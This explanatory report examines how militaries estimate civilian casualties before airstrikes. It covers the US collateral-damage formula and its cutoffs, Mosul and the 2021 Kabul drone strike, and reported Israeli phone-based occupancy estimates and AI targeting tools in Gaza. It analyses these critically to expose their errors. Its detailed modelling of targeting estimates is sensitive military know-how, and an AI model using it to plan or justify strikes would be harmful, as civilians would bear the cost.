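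Suppose an apartment block near a target has 10,000 square feet of floor space, a quarter of it within the outer half of the radius. With an illustrative density of four people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is 2.5 × 4 × 0.25, or 2.5 casualties. The analyst adds up the figures for all the affected places and rounds the total up, which gives three here. With a daytime density of one person per 1,000 square feet, the estimate is 0.6, which rounds up to one.

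If surveillance has established who uses a building and when, or if a commander on the ground has a more precise figure, the analyst uses that instead of the table. The Joint Chiefs call the method conservative, and some parts of it do raise the estimate. For example, the densities are based on "standard maximum" crowding, and analysts never round the total down.

The resulting estimate is still a single number. Analysts must tell the commander about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind any technique for reducing harm, but the worksheet has no column for a probability or a range.

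### Cutoffs and approval

The analyst then compares the casualty estimate with the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value, a number that senior leaders set for each operation. If the estimate is at or below the cutoff, the result is "5 Low". If it is above, the result is "5 High", and the strike needs approval from the defense secretary or the president unless they have delegated that authority. With a cutoff of two, the strike near the apartment block would be "5 Low" with the restriction "Day attack only".

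A cutoff for estimated civilian deaths mostly determines who must approve a strike. A Just Security article by former members of the military gives the example of an estimate of two deaths, for which the rules might require approval from a one-star general instead of a lower-ranking targeting team. The cutoff doesn't settle whether a strike is lawful, because a strike below it may still cause harm that is excessive for a minor target.

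The Pentagon removed the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski, then Human Rights Watch's Washington director and formerly an adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected, saying that cutoffs had forced commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. The change may have been smaller than it sounds, because Just Security reports that the authority to approve a strike still depends on tolerance levels for civilian casualties, which are now part of each operation's rules of engagement.

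### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 2009 that the method "does not predict the actual outcome of weapon employment". Both public editions assume that weapons work as designed, and both exclude from the estimate people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as passing drivers and pedestrians. The 2015 edition adds that the method does not account for secondary explosions, such as a bomb setting off hidden ammunition, and it exempts most guns and small rockets from the procedure.

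Estimates also go out of date, for example when a family moves into a house that was empty when a satellite photographed it. The 2009 edition allowed analysts to use images up to 90 days old, or up to 180 days old if nothing suggested that the area had changed.

The largest gap may be the target itself. The worksheet covers the places around the target, and includes the target only if the building also has a civilian use, although analysts add any human shields they know of, including people whose status is unknown. Identifying the target correctly is mainly someone else's job, so if intelligence officers mistake a family home for a bomb factory, the analyst can follow every step and still leave the family out of the estimate.

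*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) describes an attack in Mosul on 20 September 2015, when aircraft of the US-led coalition against the Islamic State (ISIS) bombed the neighbouring homes of Basim Razzo and his brother. The strikes killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted a video of the attack and described the houses in the caption as a car-bomb factory. It did not count the four dead as civilians until Khan and Gopal raised the case.

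### Comparing the forecasts with what happened

The obvious way to test the method is to compare its casualty estimates with the casualties found after each strike. In 2010, a study for the Joint Staff recommended using real-world data to validate the estimates. A follow-up study in 2018, co-authored by the researcher Larry Lewis, found that the process "has never been calibrated with real world data", according to Defense Daily. Lewis said this was because the work had no dedicated resources and no one was responsible for it. He noted that calibration could also show where the method overestimates harm, which would give commanders more freedom to act.

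Defense Daily also reported the Pentagon's response that the process is rigorous and that the department routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. This doesn't fully answer Lewis, because data on how far fragments fly can improve the collateral effects radius but can't show whether the analyst was right about how many people were inside.

A second strike in Mosul, on 17 March 2017, shows how large the error can be. Two ISIS snipers were firing from a building at Iraqi troops within 65 metres. A US aircraft dropped a guided bomb that killed the snipers, but the blast also set off explosives ISIS had placed there, and more than 100 civilians died. According to documents quoted by Defense Daily, bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. Earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be there, and because the threat was immediate, planners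 made no estimate, even an informal one, just before the strike. The US general who investigated concluded that the officer who approved the strike had not known about the civilians and would otherwise have refused.

This case provides little evidence about the accuracy of the Level 5 formula, since nobody used it. But the full procedure would have left the secondary explosion out of its estimate, and it would have counted the people inside only if someone had known they were there. The bomb also had a delayed fuse to make it explode inside the building. Level 4 relies on this technique to protect the neighbours, but the technique does not protect anyone in the target.

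To find out how often such errors happen, Khan and Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017. They interviewed witnesses, survivors and officials, photographed bomb fragments, and studied satellite images. Their main sample was 103 strikes in three areas that ISIS had controlled. They also gave the locations and dates to the coalition's analysts and examined the responses. They found that one in five coalition strikes had killed civilians.

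By contrast, the coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in only 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157, according to Democracy Now! (2017). Khan and Gopal used this figure to calculate that the true rate was 31 times the acknowledged one. If the 103 strikes were a random sample, the margin of error would put the true rate between roughly 13% and 29%, and even 13% is 20 times the coalition's rate. But the strikes came from only three areas, and the rate may have been higher or lower elsewhere in Iraq.

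Before the article appeared, a Central Command spokesman called the campaign "one of the most precise air campaigns in military history". The coalition had dismissed other groups' higher counts for relying on local news and testimony gathered remotely, an objection that does not apply to a survey based on site visits. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, reported that the coalition had not responded publicly three weeks after publication.

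The survey compares actual harm with the harm the coalition later acknowledged, not with the estimates made before each strike. Khan came closer to that comparison in a 2021 *New York Times* series, which drew on more than 1,300 confidential military assessments of reported civilian casualties. Mistaken identity rarely appeared as a cause in the assessments, but reporters who visited the sites found it much more often. Central Command replied that mistakes happen even with the best technology and that it tries to learn from them.

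Those files cover only reported incidents, so they cannot show how often strikes harm civilians. They are better evidence of what causes the harm. Khan told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that the one-in-five rate from the earlier survey has persisted.

### Why approved strikes tend to be worse than forecast

Lewis described "a systematic problem" of strikes on buildings causing casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving them. Poor intelligence explains some of this, but another cause is statistical and would remain even if analysts were careful. Options chosen for their low estimated harm tend to be ones whose harm was underestimated, an effect the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the "optimizer's curse" in 2006.

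Suppose a military is considering strikes on 1,000 buildings. Half are empty and half hold ten civilians each, and a strike would kill everyone inside. The estimate of civilian harm is "low" for 90% of the empty buildings and, mistakenly, for 20% of the occupied ones. Planners approve every strike with a "low" estimate.

| Report (illustrative) | Empty buildings | Occupied buildings | Total | Average number of people inside |
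|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 450 | 100 | 550 | 1.8 |
| High | 50 | 400 | 450 | 8.9 |
| All buildings | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 5.0 |

The method is useful because it cuts the average number of people in a targeted building from 5.0 to 1.8. But planners who treat "low" as zero expect no deaths and kill 1,000 people. About 18% of the approved buildings are occupied. The figures here are invented, so the similarity to Khan and Gopal's one in five is a coincidence.

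The cutoff also hides the method's overestimates. If the estimate for an empty building is high, nobody attacks it, so nobody learns that the estimate was wrong. Anyone who reviews only the strikes that took place will therefore find underestimates, where people died in a building with a low estimate, but no overestimates.

How far planners can trust a "low" report depends on how many of the city's buildings are occupied. With the same error rates, 2% of the approved buildings would be occupied in a city where 90% of buildings are empty, compared with 67% in a besieged city where 90% are occupied. Planners who learned to trust "low" reports in the first city would badly underestimate the risk to civilians in the second.

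In this example, reading "low" as zero is itself a mistake, but Smith and Winkler point out that the effect also occurs when estimates are correct on average. Suppose that every building holds exactly five people and that each estimate is equally likely to be one, five or nine. The estimates average five, so they have no overall bias. But with a cutoff of two, planners approve strikes only on buildings estimated to hold one person, and each strike kills five.

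The gap between estimated and actual deaths grows as planners compare more options. If they choose the lowest of three such estimates, they will expect 2.3 deaths on average, and if they choose the lowest of ten, they will expect 1.1, but the true number is five in both cases. The same can happen when an analyst tries different weapons and times of day until the estimate falls below the cutoff. Some of the reduction is real, since a smaller bomb does less damage, but some may come from choosing the option whose harm was most underestimated.

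If the estimates contain any useful information, the option with the lowest estimate is usually still the best one. But that estimate is too low, which matters when a commander compares it with a fixed cutoff or with the military advantage of the strike.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the average for similar cases before using it:

corrected estimate = average + w × (original estimate − average)

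The weight w measures the method's reliability as the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between buildings rather than error. When every building holds five people, all the variation is error, so w is zero and every corrected estimate is five. If w were 0.6, an original estimate of one would become 2.6, above the cutoff of two. This formula assumes that the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true numbers. For a method that reports only "low" or "high", the correction is to replace "low" with 1.8.

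A corrected estimate saves lives only if it changes a decision. With a cutoff of one, planners would no longer approve strikes automatically after a "low" report. They could refuse them all or look again. Suppose they check the 550 buildings a second time, using a method that has the same error rates but errs independently of the first. This rules out strikes on 80 of the 100 occupied buildings and on 45 empty ones. Of the 425 buildings that remain, 20 are occupied, and the average number of people inside falls to 0.5, below the cutoff. As in the flood example, the second check helps much less if both checks miss people for the same reason.

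Planners can make any of these corrections only if they know the error rates, which requires reliable counts after strikes. If investigators in the example recognised only 20 of the 100 strikes that killed civilians, they would conclude that a "low" building holds 0.4 people on average instead of 1.8, and the corrected estimate would be almost as misleading as the original. Planners also cannot use counts at bombed sites to find empty buildings that the method wrongly rated "high". To find those, they would have to check a sample of the buildings they decided not to attack.

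### Civilian-harm offices and the 2026 report

The Pentagon began building a system for this kind of learning in August 2022, when it adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. In December 2023 it issued 52 pages of rules for carrying out the plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*. The rules require regional commands to have dedicated teams that collect and assess reports of civilian harm. Assessors must not have been directly involved in the strike they are assessing.

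In 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the office responsible for the plan and a related centre for civilian protection. The rules were still in place, at least on paper, in August 2026, when the department, by then renamed the Department of War, cited them as its current procedure in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*.

The department concluded that US operations in 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243, all of them in three airstrikes on Yemen in April. The deadliest, on the port of Ras Isa, killed 80 people and injured 171. For a strike near Saada, the report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, while its text reverses the two numbers. The published totals match the table. The assessors relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources. They did not visit the sites or interview witnesses because the areas were contested.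 Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen.

The US count includes an incident if it is "more likely than not" that a US operation harmed civilians. The Department of War explains that evidence of harm is enough unless there is stronger evidence against it. This test is reasonable for deciding whether to acknowledge a particular incident, but it can distort a total, just as the Harvard manual's similar test can distort the expected harm from a series of strikes. A total meant for calibration would weight each incident by its probability.

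The count also depends on who qualifies as a civilian. The department excludes civilians who lost their legal protection by taking part in hostilities. It reports no civilian casualties from its 2025 strikes on people it calls "narco-terrorists" in the Western Hemisphere, and refers readers to the legal definitions of civilians and combatants.

Corrections can take years. After a strike near El Burr in Somalia in April 2018, US Africa Command acknowledged the deaths of a woman and a child. After civil society groups supplied new information, the command reopened the case, re-examined the video with new methods, and concluded in 2025 that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. The 2026 report also adds eight deaths from a ground operation in Iraq in January 2018, for which assessors did interview witnesses and visit the site. Such findings improve the historical record but come too late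 to correct the estimates for other strikes in the same campaign.

The department doesn't publish the casualty estimates that commanders saw before the three strikes in Yemen, so outsiders cannot tell whether the commanders expected 153 deaths or none. Records of how the military chose its targets can also be incomplete. After one strike in Iraq, Central Command said it had "no way of knowing" whether AI was used. The military cannot compare the accuracy of estimates made with and without AI unless it records which tools it used for each strike.

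## The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul, killing ten civilians. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The other nine were members of his family, including seven children. The military rarely discloses the civilian estimate behind a strike, but officials later explained in some detail what the people responsible for this one had believed. They had followed Ahmadi's car for eight hours and had come to think it carried a bomb meant for US forces at the city's airport.

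### Eight hours of following a car

US forces were evacuating people through Kabul airport in the last days of their war in Afghanistan. On 26 August, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans there. According to a press briefing by General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, US forces received more than 60 intelligence reports about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some reports matched drone footage of Kabul, and others conflicted with it. The reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

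Intelligence also suggested that ISIS-K planners were using a particular compound. On the morning of 29 August, the strike cell, a team in Qatar that directed the operation, had as many as six drones watching the compound. Ahmadi's car pulled up at 8:52.

| Time | What the drones saw | What the strike cell took it to mean | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | The car stops at the compound and a man hands over a bag | Contact with ISIS-K, whose bomber had used a computer bag on 26 August | Ahmadi's boss gave him a laptop bag |
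| 9:35 to 11:22 | Three men visit a building and unload bags and jugs | A possible match for a report that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | The building was the aid group's office |
| 2:00 to 3:47 | Men load the trunk | Explosives | Containers of water for Ahmadi's home |
| 4:51 | The car backs into a courtyard and a man approaches | A bomber and an accomplice, three kilometres from the airport | Ahmadi was home, and the man was his cousin |

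Many of the innocent explanations came from *The New York Times*, which reconstructed Ahmadi's day almost minute by minute, partly from security-camera footage. Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021) describes how that investigation and a separate one by *The Washington Post* challenged the military's account while Central Command was still investigating.

In 2023, the *Times* obtained 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation file. According to Airwars, one official told the investigators that the way the driver "carefully" and "gingerly" loaded the car had contributed to the decision to strike. But people also tend to load full water containers carefully, because they are heavy.

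### Who was in the courtyard

The missile hit at 4:53. Just before, the strike cell had reported two adult men, one in the car and one beside it. It considered both part of the plot, so its civilian estimate was zero. McKenzie said the team fired while the car was parked, and set the missile to explode inside it, to reduce the risk to civilians. The rules for this self-defence strike reportedly required "reasonable certainty", not "near certainty", about the target and the absence of civilians.

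The video contained evidence that the estimate was wrong. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and found that a child was visible two minutes before launch. He told Stars and Stripes (2021) and other outlets that the child's presence was "100% not obvious" unless someone was looking hard for it. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that Said later told the *Times* that four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before launch.

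An anonymous senior official had given the *Post* a different explanation, quoted in Common Dreams (2021). The official said that the missile took about 30 seconds to arrive and that three children approached the car in that time. Some children may have approached then, but Said's findings show that others were already there.

Trees and an overhang limited the cameras' view, according to the investigation file. By Central Command's timeline, the car had been in the courtyard for only about two minutes, so the eight hours of surveillance had revealed little about who was there. CNN and the *Times* reported that CIA analysts working elsewhere had seen signs of children, but that their warning did not reach the strike cell in time. Support teams could send context to the strike cell only by secure chat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike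 That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*.

### Counting one assumption five times

Said attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. He thought the intelligence was probably sound, but that the team had wrongly linked it to that house and that car. The team then saw ordinary errands as preparations for an attack.

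Suppose there is a 1% chance that a driver is an attacker, or odds of 1 to 99. Five clues then appear, each three times as likely if the driver is an attacker as if he is not. By Bayes' rule, each clue triples the odds if the clues are independent, meaning that seeing one does not make another more likely, either among attackers or among innocent drivers. The five clues together raise the odds to 243 to 99, a probability of 71%.

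If all five clues repeat one assumption, only the first should count, so the odds are 3 to 99 and the probability is 3%. If the clues are partly dependent, the probability is between 3% and the figure for independent clues. For example, it is 6% if each of the last four clues adds only enough information to multiply the odds by 1.2.

The loaded trunk shows how this double counting can happen. Drone video showed men loading containers into it, which an attacker or an aid worker might do. If both were equally likely to do it, the video should not have changed the odds that the driver was an attacker. But an analyst who already suspects the driver may record the containers as "explosives", which an innocent driver would almost never carry. The record then seems to be strong evidence of an attack, though most of its strength comes from the suspicion it is supposed to test.

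The car was also a weak clue. Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan, and anyone who watches for one long enough will probably see one. If one car in 20 is a white Corolla and 30 innocent drivers stop near a compound in a day (both figures are illustrative), there is a 79% chance that at least one of them is driving a white Corolla. McKenzie said the team tracked other people that day but lacked the resources to follow any of them as closely as Ahmadi. The team therefore had little basis for judging how unusual his day was.

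Some of the evidence may have been independent. McKenzie said that ISIS-K fired rockets from the compound less than a day after the strike, which supports the original suspicion about the place. But Just Security cites later *Times* reporting that the military still did not know where the ISIS-K site was. The report about supplies was also separate intelligence, but as McKenzie described it, it did not identify a car. Said's full report is classified, so outsiders cannot quantify the strength of the strike cell's evidence. The calculation shows only that a long list of clues can justify much less confidence than it seems to.

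### How a belief about the driver changed the civilian estimate

The strike cell judged the second man, Ahmadi's cousin, by his apparent connection to Ahmadi. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether anyone checked further. The cousin was a former US military contractor. If Ahmadi was innocent, there was little reason to think his cousin was a fighter, so the two men's statuses were not independent.

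Doubt about whether the driver was an attacker should also have affected the estimate of how many other people were nearby. Children are more likely to come out to meet a relative returning from work than to gather around a bomber's car. Suppose that a person approaching an attacker's car would be an accomplice 90% of the time, but that anyone approaching an innocent driver's car would be a civilian. Suppose also that the chance of four unseen children being nearby is 10% if the driver is an attacker and 70% if he is not, and that the missile would kill everyone there.

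| Chance the driver is an attacker (illustrative) | Expected civilian deaths: driver | Second man | Children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 71% | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 1.74 |
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2.73 | 4.67 |

Every row of the table assumes the same video. A planner who treats the driver's guilt as certain expects half a civilian death, while one who puts the chance of guilt at 3% expects nearly five. An analyst who estimated the number of bystanders separately, after the team had settled on the target, would miss most of this difference.

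Even with the corrected estimate, a planner who only adds up expected deaths might still choose to strike. A bombing as deadly as the one on 26 August would kill 183 people, so a 3% chance of one means about 5.4 expected deaths, slightly more than the 4.67 from the strike. But US forces had other defences, and McKenzie said they had closed the airport gates. If these measures halved the number of people a bomb would kill, holding fire would lead to 2.7 expected deaths and the strike would be the worse choice. In either case, the doubt rule would protect a driver who was 97% likely to be a civilian.

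### The first reports after the strike

Officials' belief that the car carried a bomb also influenced how they interpreted the explosion. A Central Command spokesman said that "significant secondary explosions" indicated a substantial amount of explosive material. Investigators later concluded that the fireball most likely came from a propane tank behind the car, although they could not rule out a small amount of explosives. Civilian experts consulted by the *Post* and the *Times* had pointed out that nearby structures were intact and the trees still had leaves.

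The military also suspected civilian deaths sooner than its public statements suggested. On the day of the strike, the spokesman said the command had "no indications" of civilian casualties but was assessing the possibility. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that six of nine witnesses in the investigation file had learned of possible civilian deaths immediately after the strike. Within three hours, analysts believed that three children had died. McKenzie said the command had acknowledged possible casualties about six hours after the strike. Yet on 1 September, General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called the strike "righteous" and said it had killed an ISIS facilitator. McKenzie publicly admitted the mistake on 17 September.

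### No violation of law and no discipline

Air Force Inspector General Sami Said interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had taken part in the strike. His one-page summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributed the deaths to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of law, including the law of war. Said called the strike "an honest mistake" and considered the strike team's conclusions "not unreasonable" given the information it had.

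Good faith alone does not satisfy the law of war's reasonable-commander test. McKenzie had said the strike "was not a rushed strike", but Said thought the short timeline made careful analysis difficult. The time available affects which precautions were feasible. Just Security's article calls it hard to fathom how such ordinary behaviour could seem to confirm a threat. It also criticises the strike cell for not knowing that one of Ahmadi's stops was an aid group's office. These objections cast serious doubt on whether the team took feasible precautions, but the classified evidence could strengthen or weaken them.

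Said left decisions about discipline to the chain of command. McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, head of US Special Operations Command, reviewed his report and recommended no punishment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*. McKenzie was therefore helping to assess a strike for which he had said in September that he was "fully responsible". Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved their recommendations in December 2021.

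Critics had already objected to Said's findings. In Amnesty International USA's *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), Daphne Eviatar called the explanation that "mistakes were made" insufficient and said that military leaders had left long-standing problems unaddressed. Just Security's article warned that operators might conclude they need only keep doing their jobs and "try to be better". Inquirer News' *No US troops to be punished over deadly Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that Pentagon spokesman John Kirby responded to the criticism over discipline by saying there was "not a strong enough case" for personal accountability. He told NPR (2021) and other outlets that the strike resulted from a breakdown in process and that nobody should draw wider conclusions from one outcome.

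Kirby's explanation is a reason to look beyond the individual operators, and it makes the procedures more important. The Kabul strike took place under unusual pressure, but Airwars found similar errors in other declassified files on earlier strikes. In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, a strike killed a child whom observers had taken for "an unknown heavy object". Reviewers recognised a possible smaller person when they watched the video on a 62-inch television. In Raqqa, Syria, in 2016, coalition forces watched a building for six hours, wrongly concluded that people there had weapons and tactical vests, and killed at least seven civilians.

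### Challenging the interpretation

Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing during operations, and a review of how strike cells check for civilians. He also proposed red-teaming, or assigning people to challenge a plan or an interpretation. In Kabul, a red team could have asked what an aid worker's day would look like from above. The worker might visit offices, carry a laptop, load containers, drop off colleagues in the late afternoon and drive home.

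A red team is less useful if it starts from the strike cell's summary. If the summary lists "explosives loaded at 3:47", the reviewers start with the interpretation they are supposed to question. It would be better to show some of them the raw video before telling them about the suspected plot. The team also needs enough authority to delay a strike, because objections raised after launch are too late to prevent deaths. An article in War on the Rocks calls for restoring red-teaming in US military planning as the Pentagon adopts AI, and suggests training all planners to test assumptions instead of relying only on specialists.

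### What an automated system would have to record

Software that combines several feeds into one probability can make the same mistake. Suppose a video analyst types "possible explosives" in a chat, and an officer copies this into an intelligence summary. If each report triples the odds and the software treats the chat and the summary as separate sources, it will multiply the odds by nine instead of three for a single observation.

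To avoid this, the software has to store what a sensor detected separately from what someone inferred. It should record "four containers loaded" as an observation and "explosives" as an inference, together with the earlier beliefs the inference depends on. Each entry also needs a link to its original source, so that copies do not count as new evidence. If an analyst later decides that the compound has no connection to ISIS-K, the software can then recalculate every estimate that relied on that connection. It should keep conflicting reports in the same record, since deleting them would make the evidence look more consistent than it was.

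The record should also include the starting probability and each later change, with the time and the reason. After the strike, Just Security asked the Pentagon, among other things, when it had decided the target was an "ISIS facilitator" and how confident it had been. A dated record would contain both answers. The software should also store joint probabilities for the people near a target, such as the chance that the driver and the second man are both civilians. If it stored a separate label for each man, the second man would still be marked as a fighter after the evidence against the driver had been discredited.

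Even a complete record cannot show how strong each clue is. The factor of three in the example depends on how often innocent drivers do the same things as attackers, and estimating that requires records of drivers nobody suspected.

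## Estimating who is at home in Gaza from mobile phone signals

Analysts in Kabul followed one car for eight hours and still misjudged who was near it. For many of the buildings it bombed in Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used mobile phone signals from the surrounding neighbourhood to estimate how many people were inside, without watching the buildings themselves.

The war began after armed groups led by Hamas attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Six days later, the IDF ordered the residents of northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. Many left but others stayed, so a list of a building's prewar residents no longer showed who was there.

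### From a neighbourhood to a building

Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis based on press reports, describes the method. The IDF has long divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks. Software estimates the number of active phones in each sector from the signals that reach cell towers. It compares phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels to work out what share of the residents remain. Intelligence officers then assume that people left every building in the sector at the same rate:

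civilian estimate = prewar residents of the building × share of the sector's residents who remain

If half the sector's residents remain, a building that used to house ten people counts as holding five.

Much of what is known about this last step comes from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call that draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the software estimated the number of prewar residents from the size of the building and a list of the people who lived there. Its estimates were not always whole numbers. In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time checking how many people were in a house, but after 7 October they largely stopped, to save time.

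The IDF was reportedly still using the method in 2025. In +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb them*, two unnamed intelligence sources said that evacuation tables marked a neighbourhood "green" if 0 to 20% of its population remained. One said the whole area where he worked in Khan Younis, in southern Gaza, was green although it clearly still had residents. In late May, an airstrike there hit the home of Alaa al-Najjar, a doctor, killing nine of her ten children and fatally wounding her husband. The army said it had targeted "suspects" and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. The formula would count a family of twelve in a green sector as 2.4 people at most, though +972 Magazine does not report the estimate for that house.

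### What is documented and what the IDF disputes

The evidence is strongest for the map of sectors, which the IDF showed to journalists in October 2023. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha told *The New York Times* that the system was not "100 percent perfect" but gave the information needed to make a decision. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that journalists who visited a control room in Beersheba that December saw a colour-coded map that purported to show where Gaza's more than two million people were sheltering. The software also used aerial surveillance and information from local sources, according to Dawn, so its figures for whole sectors may have been more accurate than phone counts alone.

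In May 2024, researchers found data for the 620 blocks in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website, where the military had apparently published it by mistake. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the data resembled press descriptions of the evacuation system and that the military also seemed to use it to project civilian harm. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or how the military used it.

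In a statement to *The Guardian*, the IDF said that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm for each target, based on "a variety of assessment methods and intelligence gathering measures". It did not say whether phone data was one of those methods. It rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The IDF also disputes reports about Lavender. According to Abraham's sources, this system scored Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at its peak marked 37,000 of them. The IDF calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says the military uses no AI that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. That is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation, described by Human Rights Watch, in which a senior Israeli intelligence officer explained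 a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists".

| Reported practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tracking evacuation by phone in 620 sectors | The IDF showed journalists the map |
| Using population figures about ten years old | Data that Human Rights Watch found online, with its use unconfirmed |
| Applying the sector's rate to each building, usually without watching it | Unnamed officers; the IDF says it assesses each target individually |
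| Alerting officers when a marked person enters a location | Human Rights Watch confirmed that a tool does this, but no other technical details |
| Marking sectors "green" in 2025 despite visible residents | Two unnamed sources |

### Households leave together

Even an exactly correct rate for a sector is a poor guide to how many people are in one building. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a sector's residents have left and that a house there had ten residents before the war. An average of five would remain whether they decided separately or together. If each resident decided independently, with a one-half probability of leaving, the number remaining would usually be close to five and would be nine or more only about 1% of the time. If the household left or stayed together, all ten would remain half the time and nobody would remain the other half.

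Bombing many such houses at random would kill the same number of people on average whether residents leave independently or as a household, but an attacker would learn different amounts from a single observation. If an analyst finds that one resident is at home and people leave independently, this reveals nothing about the other nine, and the expected number in the house rises only from 5 to 5.5. If households stay together, it rises to 10. A brief check is therefore much more informative when families move together, because detecting one person is enough.

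Real families fall between these extremes, since some will have sent the children south and left a grandparent behind. Records of the dead suggest that many stayed together. UN figures cited by Abraham show that 6,120 of those killed in the first month, more than half of the total, belonged to 1,340 families. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* documents at least 65 incidents in October 2023 that each killed 20 or more civilians, and finds that more than nine in ten of the women and children killed died in residential buildings. These records can't show what share of families stayed together, because strikes on empty houses add no deaths to them.

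### When the target comes home

The method has a worse problem when the military times a strike to a person's return. According to Abraham's sources, a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" followed thousands of people the military had marked as targets and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home. The strikes usually came at night, with whole families present.

The sector's rate covers all its houses, but the officer needs the rate for houses whose target has just come home. In statistical terms, the rate comes from the wrong reference class, or group of cases. Suppose that 100 houses each held a marked man and ten relatives before the war. Fifty families left, 50 stayed, and every man is with his family. All the alerts then come from the 50 occupied houses, which hold ten relatives each, but the formula gives five. In a green sector where only 20 families stayed, the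 formula gives two, although a house with an alert still holds ten. The error is largest in the emptiest sectors, where the estimate makes a strike easiest to approve.

Some men may have stayed behind or come back alone after their families left. Let r be the share of families that stayed, and s the share of men from departed families who are at home anyway. If every man whose family stayed is at home too, the expected number of relatives in a house with an alert is:

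10 × r / (r + (1 − r) × s)

| Share of men from departed families who are at home (illustrative) | Relatives expected if half the families stayed | Relatives expected if a fifth stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| *Reported formula* | *5* | *2* |

The formula is right only in the last case, where a man is equally likely to be at home whether or not his family is there. It would overstate the number of relatives only if men were more likely to be at home once their families had gone. Nobody has published figures that would settle this, but the officers' description of night strikes on full houses suggests that s was well below one. When the target is a weapons store or a tunnel, the choice of building doesn't depend on who is at home, so the sector's rate may be a fair starting point.

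An alert also goes out of date. One officer told Abraham of a target who came home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were inside. The alert can also be wrong from the start, because it follows a phone. Another officer said a common mistake occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The man the military counts as a fighter is then a civilian too. Abraham's sources put Lavender's overall error rate at about 10%, which would add 0.1 to the expected civilian deaths from each strike on a man it had marked, not counting his family.

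### People the phones miss

Phone counts can miss people who are present, just as cameras can. A phone with a flat battery drops out of the count, as it would if its owner had left the sector. Gaza's only power plant ran out of fuel on 11 October 2023, and Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes disruptions to telephone services almost immediately after the war began. If 40% of a sector's residents remain but only 60% of their phones still work, phone activity is 24% of its prewar level.

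Israeli military software assessed whether to bomb 50 buildings in northern Gaza and gave approval if less than 25% of the population seemed to be there, according to TRT World's *How Israeli military's AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death* (2024), which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation. Soldiers told the *Post* that the calculation did not account for switched-off phones, poor signal or children without phones. The software could therefore have approved strikes in a sector where 40% of people remained.

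Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, fewer than one for every two people. Comparing current use with prewar use corrects for people who never had a phone, but only if they leave at the same rate as people who had one. If the other adults take the household's phones south to find shelter while a grandmother stays with the children, most of the household is still at home, without a phone. Muhammad Shehada, a political analyst from Gaza, told +972 Magazine that no neighbourhood was fully evacuated, because elderly people, people with disabilities and orphans often had nobody to help them leave.

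Displacement causes the opposite problem, since people may shelter in buildings where they never lived. Suppose 200 people remain in a sector of 100 houses that used to hold ten each. The formula gives an estimate of two people per house. If the 200 have gathered in ten houses, each of those holds 20 people and the other 90 are empty. One of Abraham's sources described bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

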